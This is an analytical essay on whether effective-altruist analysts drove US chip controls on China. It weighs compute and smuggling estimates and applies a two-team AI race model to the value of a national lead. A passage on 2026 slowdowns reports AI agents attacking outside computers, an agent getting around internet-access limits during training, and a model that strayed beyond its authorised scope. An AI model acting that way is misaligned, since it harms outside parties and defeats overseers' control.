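The best-known accusation appeared in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. In his 2023 article, Davis argued that longtermists had quietly pressed the White House for years to take a harder line on China, and that public documents showed them to be key players in the October 2022 controls. He went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), writing that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET.

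Davis was describing influence, and his account suggests little drift, because he thinks these people were pushing for controls from the start. His evidence of influence is that CSET's analysts had recommended something like the policy, and that some of them held White House jobs when the government adopted it. They therefore probably contributed, but this doesn't show that they directed the policy, since other officials took part and may have wanted it for their own reasons.

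Davis also points to the official text of the rules, which explains that China uses supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to monitor its citizens. He thinks this could have come from a CSET paper. But Washington had stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputers almost four years before CSET existed, so officials were already worried about Chinese supercomputing.

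Effective altruists debated *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* on their forum. The person who posted it saw a dilemma, since the movement wants both to make AI safe and to prevent a conflict between great powers. One commenter objected that Schmidt did not seem to be a longtermist and had, if anything, sped up AI. The commenter also disputed Davis's claim that the controls devastated supply chains, because China had 10 per cent or less of the chip market and most factories elsewhere were running below capacity. Davis had blamed the controls for both a shortage and a glut of chips, and the commenter thought neither charge was true.

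The same commenter accepted the central charge that CSET had been a major contributor to the October 2022 controls, and found the point about rising tension with China "fairly concerning". They thought that whether CSET's contribution had been good or bad depended on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

Much of the discussion was about who counts as a longtermist. One side thought that if organisations that began with longtermist ideas keep joining the AI race, people should conclude that longtermism does harm in practice. The other side replied that worrying about extinction doesn't make someone a longtermist. Any count of safety-motivated analysts who became hawks similarly depends on whom one includes. Including Schmidt, who chaired the commission and has warned publicly about the risks of AI, would raise the count, while limiting it to people who had described safety as their reason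 for working on the subject would lower it.

Jacobin returned to the subject in August 2026 with *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity*, which argues that technology companies use the contest with China to protect themselves from regulation. Its first example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI fired him. In it he compared the work of AI companies to the building of the atomic bomb and described a race with China that would decide "the future of the free world". He had previously worked for a charitable fund with close ties to effective altruism, and he believes that controlling very capable AI is one of the world's most important problems. He clearly combines fear of AI with hawkishness, but he came to the subject from an AI company and is not a China specialist.

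### The forum dispute

Aschenbrenner's essay set off a frank public discussion of drift. Ben West wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he used to think it a bit silly to avoid talking about the power of AI for fear of an arms race, since defence officials would hardly listen to "random internet charity nerds", but the essay made him reconsider. When a congressional commission recommended a crash programme to build AGI in November 2024, some participants in the discussion blamed themselves and their friends. David Mathers asked whether anyone had hard evidence that Aschenbrenner had influenced the commissioners, as he had searched their report for the name and not found it.

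Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, passed on a rumour that many effective altruists in policy jobs around Open Philanthropy had been "quite hawkish for many years", and that several leaders basically agreed with what Aschenbrenner wrote about China. He gave this about even odds of being true, and asked Muehlhauser and Matheny, among others, to clarify their positions. He added that agreeing with Aschenbrenner about China did not mean endorsing a Manhattan Project. Even if the rumour is right, "for many years" suggests a long-held view more than a recent change of mind.

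A user called Dicentra remembered CSET differently, as "very anti-escalatory towards China". Dicentra's impression, from memory, was that CSET's early researchers showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, and that effective altruists took part because they thought false fears made an arms race more likely. CSET's early publications offer some support for this. Matheny expected the American lead to last, Flynn wrote that leadership in AI was "America's to lose", and neither claimed that China was about to overtake the United States.

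Habryka replied that the export controls were "a pretty central example" of hawkishness toward China. He granted that Toner had written a good deal to dispel hawkish views, but said that at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas he had heard many people who feared an AI catastrophe express very hawkish ones. Dicentra conceded that the controls were harder to judge, and said they appealed to some of those involved because they set China back without doing much to speed up American AI. Dicentra thought some of these people did want overwhelming dominance over China, but not through heavy investment in AI.

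Habryka and Dicentra used the word "hawkish" differently. Habryka applied it to anyone who wanted the United States to dominate, and Dicentra mainly to those who exaggerated the Chinese threat or wanted to race. Someone who publishes sober estimates of Chinese AI and also recommends controls on chip machinery, as CSET did in its first two years, is a hawk by Habryka's definition but a calming influence by Dicentra's.

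Michael Dickens thought that the effective altruists he knew, online and in person, agreed that arms races were bad, and that the hawks were mainly policy staff and company leaders. Another participant, apparently the user AGB, remembered that the need to beat China had been a much more common argument among effective altruists between about 2020 and 2022, and probably the mainstream one just before ChatGPT appeared. AGB cited the blogger Scott Alexander as an example, who had described China as the biggest obstacle to slowing AI through regulation. Someone who spent more time among AI pessimists had not noticed any such shift.

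If AGB's memory is right, the movement became less hawkish while some of its policy experts kept their views. This would explain why other effective altruists were surprised in 2024 by hawkish analysts who had published their support for controls years before. But this is one person's memory, and checking it would take a survey of the movement from 2021 or so.

### Why analysts might favour hawkish work

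The simplest explanation is that the analysts found the arguments convincing. Matheny and Flynn gave reasons that anyone can check, and a person who fears loss of control could support equipment controls because they slow one group of developers without helping another. Neither man makes that argument in the two documents, though. They wrote about national security, human rights and American industry, and did not mention accidents or loss of control. Someone who feared an AI catastrophe and someone who only wanted America to stay ahead could both have signed the letter to the Commerce Department, so we can't tell from the documents how much concern about safety influenced the analysts.

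Habryka suggested that many effective altruists in AI policy regard an AI with "China's values" as about as bad as one that nobody controls. That belief alone would be enough to make an honest, safety-minded person a hawk. In the illustrative calculation given earlier, if Chinese control counts as 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 46 units without a race and 32 with one. Dickens thought the belief unreasonable, because Chinese values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good lives.

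Another explanation is that disagreeing with the hawks is bad for a career in Washington. One participant in the forum thread had the impression that people mostly adopted hawkish views "after spending a bunch of time in DC". The participant suggested, without being sure, that being "pro-China" was very damaging there, and that few people wanted to hear that AI would be extremely powerful but that there was no hurry to beat China to it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Who's Afraid of the PRC*, politicians in both parties were wary of being labelled "soft on China" before the 2024 election. Toner told ChinaTalk that competition with China was the organising principle of American national security when she entered the field around 2017, and that officials dismissed the AI community's objections to talk of a race as noise.

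The effect on analysts is harder to establish, because someone who gave in to pressure would publish the same paper as someone persuaded by a good argument. Nobody seems to have compared what analysts wrote before and after moving to Washington, or asked them anonymously what they think. In the one case with a long record, the dates also fit badly with pressure as an explanation. Matheny supported equipment controls in CSET's first month, before the institute could have influenced him, though he had already spent years in the intelligence services.

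In its guide to careers related to China, 80,000 Hours warns that it is hard to keep empathy for people in another country if one's colleagues have none, and advises readers to "resist influence by osmosis" from their surroundings. It also warns, as noted earlier, of pressure inside national security think tanks. The guide does not claim that this has happened to anyone in particular. Toner spent six years at CSET before she became its interim head, and in 2025 she still supported some controls while doubting that Washington knew what they were for. She might have resisted such influence, or there might have been less of it than 80,000 Hours fears.

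Hawkish analysts may also be more likely to get jobs writing controls. Many government posts and some think tank posts require a security clearance, which only US citizens can get. 80,000 Hours warns that close ties to China can disqualify even some citizens, and Toner has suggested that long stays in China or regular contact with Chinese nationals can make a clearance harder to get. A specialist who has spent years organising dialogues in Beijing may therefore be unable to join the National Security Council staff, while an analyst in Washington who studied Chinese chip imports doesn't face this obstacle. This would make the government more hawkish than the field as a whole, even if no one changed their views.

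The effect would be weaker at think tanks, since 80,000 Hours expects that only a small fraction of their jobs need a clearance. China also created a barrier in March 2021, when it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country. The measures barred those targeted from travelling to China, and an institute that can't send staff there has less reason to hire people for cooperative work.

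Funding explains the scale of the early work better than its direction. Open Philanthropy paid for a large institute, and its later grants to CSET were for general support, which does not favour one conclusion over another. The foundation kept funding CSET after its analysts publicly argued for controls. It may have approved of that work, or it may have valued CSET's other work. Davis treats the money as evidence of an agenda, but the agenda in the grant documents was to make officials worry more about accidents.

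Schneider told Toner that there was now "so much money riding on this research", unlike a few years earlier, and that more people in the debate were acting in bad faith. Toner said that AI companies use competition with China to justify everything from faster data-centre permits to avoiding regulation. That money became important only after Matheny, Flynn and Khan had published their views. If it has influenced anyone, it has more likely influenced people who joined the field later.

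Selection and honest argument fit the record better than conversion does. CSET began with security professionals and a director who already wanted some controls, and staff who supported controls then took jobs where they could work on the policy. The risk of seeming soft on China may have kept some doubters quiet or out of government, but the evidence for this is little more than impressions.

### Movement the other way

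Some of the pressure in Washington eased in 2025. Schneider thought the second Trump administration had lost interest in competing with China, and Toner said people outside the technology world were no longer sure what American policy toward China was. She described two groups in Trump's coalition, the "tech right", which wanted to sell to China, and a populist wing that would rather slow AI down. Neither was as concerned with competition as earlier officials had been. She found this disconcerting but thought it might also create "potentially productive space". If fear of seeming soft had kept many analysts from recommending cooperation, one would expect more of them to recommend it once that fear faded.

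A few signs fit that prediction. In 2025 RAND, which Matheny had gone on to run, published advice on engaging with China about AI security. That July, Toner went back to China for the first time in years to attend the World AI Conference in Shanghai. She also reported from a discussion with Chinese participants that their own organisers could not agree on whether to talk only about superintelligence. In 2026 she was giving interviews about how to pace AI development, while her colleagues at CSET published a study of how to verify the location of exported chips, a way to enforce the export controls. This looks more like the mixture of work in 2019 and 2020 than a change of course.

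Some pushback had come earlier from within the AI safety community. In September 2023, the forum post *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* criticised a widely read AI safety newsletter for treating each country as a single buyer of chips. The post described the newsletter as one of the best in the field, and therefore worth correcting, and did not accuse it of bad intentions.

The clearest changes of mind on record come from people who cite the growing power of AI as the reason. By 2026, Amodei had come to seek Chinese cooperation on a slowdown, and McGuire had come to regard Chinese access to American cloud computing as a loophole.

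## Do chip controls create a lead, and does a lead make AI safer?

People who support chip controls for the sake of safety are claiming both that the controls hold Chinese AI back and that American developers handle AI more carefully when they are further ahead. Analysts have tested the first claim by counting chips and comparing models, and their estimates have wide margins of error. Evidence on the second comes from a mathematical model published in 2013 and, since the summer of 2026, from a few cases of companies slowing down.

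### How much compute China has

Analysts usually compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and a chip that does half as many operations per second counts as half of one. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the United States received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute from 2022 to October 2026, and that China received about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself. The researchers used customs records, so chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries do not count toward China's share.

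In spring 2026, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count all the compute Chinese companies could use at home and abroad.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
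| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at 2.8 million, ChinaTalk reported the next day. The two did not share figures until both had finished, though Corvino warns that both may be wrong in ways that happen to match. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If these estimates are right, the whole Chinese AI industry has access to less than twice as much compute as OpenAI alone.

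The H100-equivalent is a crude unit. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 at running a finished model for users. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025, and these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria's total also includes chips that have since burned out.

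His breakdown shows that the first controls barely limited raw computing power. The A800 and H800 calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced and differed mainly in exchanging data with one another more slowly. DeepSeek used H800s for both V3 and R1, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s before Washington restricted them in October 2023, so a fair test of the controls starts in late 2023.

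### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling reduces the effect of the controls, and nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way through legitimate buyers, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, and Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

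The researchers then scaled the figure up to include undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators catch between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a middle value of 25 per cent, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. This gave a median of 530,000. For their other estimate, they multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and got 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, the same share Feith gave the Senate. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's compute.

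Other researchers have found signs of the same trade. Epoch AI analysed trade data in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips through companies without the proper credentials. It could document only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, so this is evidence that the route exists but little evidence of how many chips move through it.

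Renting chips abroad, which was generally legal until the November 2026 rule, is the largest source in Zakaria's table and the one he trusts least. He built the figure from known projects in Southeast Asia, above all a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and added an allowance for unreported deals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because American cloud companies own most of the world's AI chips and do not publish who rents them. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can train their largest models on distant machines, since data takes time to travel. A reader of his article replied that distance should not be the obstacle, and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad probably matter more.

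### Chinese-made chips

If China could soon make enough good chips, the controls would create only a short lead. Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that it can't. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in compute is far wider, with Huawei at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia at 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of the range. The IFP estimate that Feith cited is lower, at 1 to 2 per cent of American capacity.

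Memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Huawei has relied on South Korean memory, some of it stockpiled and some smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent. After that, the speed of each chip matters more. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

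This fits Toner's argument for controlling machinery. Epoch AI's forecast depends heavily on those controls, which would still limit Huawei even if Washington sold China more finished chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire reaches a similar view of Huawei's prospects and concludes that Washington should keep its controls on chips as well.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) is more sceptical. It describes Chinese memory makers as "rapidly narrowing" their lag, with plans to ship a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and finds little current or historical evidence that any gap the controls create will last long. The history is real, but it gives no basis for predicting when the gap will close. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years can accept that the controls will fail by 2035 and still want them.

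Chinese claims about home-grown hardware also need checking. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that its newest chips would support it, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips in some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, costs far more than the fine-tuning that follows, and Huawei did not say which stage used its chips.

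### The H200s that did not arrive

Washington's decision to license Nvidia's H200 should have greatly weakened the controls. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia did not say how many were H200s.

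Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Financial Express. Another 600,000 are held up in Hong Kong. An H200 counts as roughly one H100, so letting them in would add about a third to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria counted inside China. Until Nvidia stopped shipping in November, Beijing's import policy did more than American licensing to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres. Supporters of controls can't count that as a success for Washington, since Beijing could reverse the policy at any time.

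### How far Chinese models trail

The lag between the best American and Chinese models matters more to a safety argument than the number of chips. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many capability tests, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). CAISI chose the tests and is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues the chip controls.

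Other measures give a smaller gap. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The two findings do not contradict each other, because a small difference in score can still represent months of work, especially on tests that leading models have nearly mastered. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, the German broadcaster DW (2026) wrote that China had gone from up to five years behind to "just a few months". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable of cyberattacks than the newest leading models.

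Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. This gap compares models by how they are released, not by country, though people sometimes quote it as China's lag because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

### Two readings of the same figures

| Evidence | Optimistic reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | China holds a tenth of the world's AI chips | Chinese companies rent more compute abroad than they get from any single source at home |
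| Smuggling | Most of the world's chips still go elsewhere, and prosecutors have broken up large rings | Up to half or more of the compute in China may have come from smugglers |
| Chinese chips | Huawei makes under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output and lacks memory | Chinese memory makers are catching up, and past controls rarely lasted |
| H200 sales | Few reached Chinese companies | Beijing stopped them, after Washington had said yes |
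| Models | The best Chinese models are seven or eight months behind | Four years of controls have left a gap of only months |

Choosing between the readings requires knowing how far ahead the United States would be without controls. IFP has tried to estimate this for compute, and Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports its projections for 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China with no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed the chip sales then under discussion. IFP supports controls, and these are projections, but the order of the three scenarios is hard to dispute, and it implies that the controls make a large difference to compute.

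The effect on models is much less certain. Alexander estimates that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years, but the measured lag is shorter. Chinese developers may make up some of the difference by learning from American models and published research. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, and OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. The controls may even have led Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* makes a more cautious claim, that restrictions raised costs in China but may also have increased the value of models that people can run and adapt themselves. Alexander rejects the idea that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient, because researchers in both countries were already looking as hard as they could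 for ways to save compute, and he sees no sign that Chinese models are more efficient than American ones.

Epoch AI's series on model lag starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't settle whether the controls create a lead. The controls have very probably reduced the compute available to Chinese developers by a large factor. This plausibly keeps their models several months further behind than they would otherwise be, but nobody has shown that it does.

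### A race between two teams

Suppose the controls do widen the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, presents a simple mathematical model of what a lead is worth. The model involves teams rather than countries, all racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, a number that measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much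 as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the difference the lead. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower accepts defeat, the follower expects (1 − enmity) × *s*. To win instead, the follower has to make up the whole lead by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − lead. Its AI then works with that probability, and success is worth 1, so it expects *s* − lead. The follower gains nothing by undercutting as long as

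*s* − lead ≤ (1 − enmity) × *s*

which rearranges to *s* ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants to win with as much safety as it can afford, so the chance of a safe outcome is the lead divided by the enmity, and never more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result and explain in words that, at that point, winning does not compensate the second team for the extra risk. The inequality follows from their payoffs.

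With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it accepts defeat (0.5 × 0.4) or cuts its precautions to win (0.4 − 0.2). If the leader tried for a safety of 0.5, the follower would expect 0.25 from accepting defeat and 0.3 from cutting its precautions, so it would cut them. If chip controls raised the lead to 0.3, but resentment of the controls raised the enmity to 0.75, the chance of a safe outcome would still be 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4.

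| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Controls widen the lead and nobody minds | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Controls widen the lead and raise enmity by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Controls raise enmity and the lead stays put | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| No controls, and better relations | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Controls make the outcome safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity. A lead of 0.2 means a fifth of the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Nobody has measured that advantage for AI, so an analyst can't convert a lead of seven months to this scale.

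Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity. If enmity differs between teams, the inequality shows that the follower's is the one that counts, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. So in a race that the United States leads, what matters is how much Chinese developers and officials would mind an American success. American hostility to China matters in the model only so far as it changes that. Sihao Huang's proposal that Washington should convince Beijing that coming second would not be a disaster is, in the model's terms, a proposal to lower the follower's enmity. Whether the controls have made relations worse is a separate question for the history of the talks.

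In the model, adding teams makes a race more dangerous when every team's capability is known to all. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, which supports the case for fewer developers. Information also raises the risk. Under the same assumptions, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, because neither can see that the race is close. Publishing estimates of how far China trails could therefore make matters worse if the gap turned out to be small, though a large gap that both sides know about lets the leader be careful.

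### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its precautions once, and nobody learns how to make AI safer during the race. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit that supporters of a lead claim, which is more time for safety research. It also ends when one team wins. In reality, the follower would keep working, and a careless Chinese system built a year after a careful American one could still cause a catastrophe.

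In the model, safety precautions also do nothing but hold a team back. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, a reader objected that a team may have to be safe in some respects to be effective. For example, a company loses customers and time if its agents break into other people's computers. If the benefits of precautions offset some of the disadvantage, the race is less dangerous than the formula implies, and a lead matters less.

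The assumption that matters most for chip controls is that the leader uses its whole lead for safety. It does so because it cares only about the final outcome and knows exactly how much safety work it can do without being overtaken. A real company may instead use its lead to make money or get further ahead.

The leader also has to beat the runner-up, and an American company's runner-up is usually another American company. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could vary between pairs of teams. If we apply their reasoning to each rival in turn, the leader's safety can't exceed its smallest ratio of lead to enmity. Suppose an American company leads its Chinese rival by 0.3, and the enmity between them is 0.75, which allows a safety of 0.4. It leads a second American company by only 0.1, with an enmity of 0.5, which allows 0.2. The leader's safety is then limited to 0.2 by its American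 rival, so doubling the lead over the Chinese company would change nothing, while halving the enmity between the two American companies would double the leader's safety.

### Whether leaders spend a lead on safety

American companies slowed down for safety reasons several times in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in July, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent got around limits on internet access during training, and OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models involving tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1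 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November, it delayed its next model by six weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

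These are real sacrifices, and a year earlier many people doubted that any company would accept them. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, so American companies could accept such delays and still stay ahead of Chinese ones. This gives some support to the idea that a national lead leaves room for caution. But OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, and a company with agents loose on other people's networks has reasons to stop whether or not it is ahead. Nobody outside the companies has established how much the lead over China influenced any of these decisions.

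In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, that a company will promise to pause only if it has a lead. Anthropic's closest competitor, however, is OpenAI, which is also in San Francisco. On 7 September 2026 the two companies' best models were tied at 53 points in the model ranking published in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Anthropic launched a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, ten days after Amodei published his call to slow down.

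Most of the American advantage in compute has gone into getting further ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, the first two full years of the tightened controls. Nvidia also finds other buyers for chips it can't sell to China or China's suppliers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on rented compute would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, but Nvidia's interim chief executive said that, because of a backlog of orders, the rule would not affect total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA. If she is right, American laboratories will probably get some of those chips, which counts against the claim that controls slow China without speeding up those laboratories.

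The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies will spend weeks on safety when something alarms them, and a lead over China probably makes that easier. There is no sign yet that any of them will voluntarily spend months on it while another American company is equally advanced.

### What safety rules would cost

A government could make the companies use their lead for safety by imposing the same rules on all of them. Opponents say this would give China the lead, but Scott Alexander estimated that the rules would shorten the lead only slightly.

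He started from the rules that American legislators were discussing in 2025, such as California's and New York's. These would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons, and tell the government what they find. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, do such tests on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a big company to do the same work, which is about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that personnel, complexity and delay would raise the figure to perhaps 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for the rules that campaigners might ask for next, including outside audits and chips that report their location.

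If the United States has ten times China's compute, a 2 per cent increase in the cost of training cuts the effective advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If the time advantage grows with the logarithm of compute, the 2 per cent increase shortens the lead by less than a week. Selling China advanced chips, by contrast, would cut the compute advantage to about two times. Alexander finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also favoured selling the chips.

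He adds that the rules might even help the United States compete. Stricter security at data centres keeps out Chinese spies as well as containing a misbehaving AI, and location tracking would make smuggling harder. Visible American caution might strengthen people in China who argue for safety. A small rule now might also prevent a panicked and much heavier one after an accident. He offers little evidence for any of these possibilities. His main calculation is stronger, because its conclusion holds even if his estimates are far off. If the rules added 20 per cent to costs, ten times what he expects, the advantage would still be more than eightfold.

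But it only covers rules that cost money. Alexander accepts that rules may one day be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and he expected China to remain short of chips until the 2030s. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested would add delay rather than expense. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so a 90-day wait would use up three months of that lead, and would do so again with each new generation of models unless Chinese developers slowed down too. They might slow somewhat, if they really do depend on learning from American models.

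Requiring every American developer to wait would solve the problem of the runner-up, since none of them could get ahead by skipping the wait. On these figures, though, two 90-day waits would use up most of the lead over China, and a third would need Beijing's consent.

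## What cooperation-minded specialists have achieved

A slowdown that outlasts the American lead would require Chinese officials and developers to see the same dangers and know how to test for them. Cooperation-minded specialists have worked toward this for several years, and Chinese policy has moved in the direction they wanted. In 2021 a committee advising China's science ministry asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times, and by 2025 the national governance framework listed loss of control and weapons misuse among the risks. But some Chinese scientists were writing about these dangers before the dialogues began, and Beijing has its own reasons for wanting AI it can control.

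Cooperative work reduces risk only after several steps. Someone translates a document or arranges a meeting, a person with influence takes up an idea, an official writes it into a rule, and a company changes how it builds or tests its models. The early steps leave records, but analysts usually have to infer the later ones.

### Translation in both directions

English translations of Chinese documents reach the people who advise governments. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites CSET's translation of the 2021 norms and Jeffrey Ding's translation of an analysis by Fu Ying. Singer later co-wrote proposals for what the American and Chinese governments should discuss, and two Brookings commentators endorsed them. Evidence that a translation changed an official's decision is much harder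 to find. CSET's translations were also available to the American commissioners who called for a race to AGI in 2024.

Translators also prevent a common misreading of the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so Ding uses both English words in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An American who reads only "safety evaluation" may think a company has tested for loss of control when the company has only been through China's pre-release review, much of which concerns political content. This mistake is getting easier to make, because officials were writing more political requirements into technical standards for AI, according to a study cited in Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

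Western writing about AI risk also reaches China, often without help from specialists. A fellow at GovAI, writing for AI Frontiers, analysed 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays, including Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fellow estimates that more than a million people read the coverage of Amodei's essay. About 85 per cent of the 61 pieces took no position on the essay they described. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. One financial news provider published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat.

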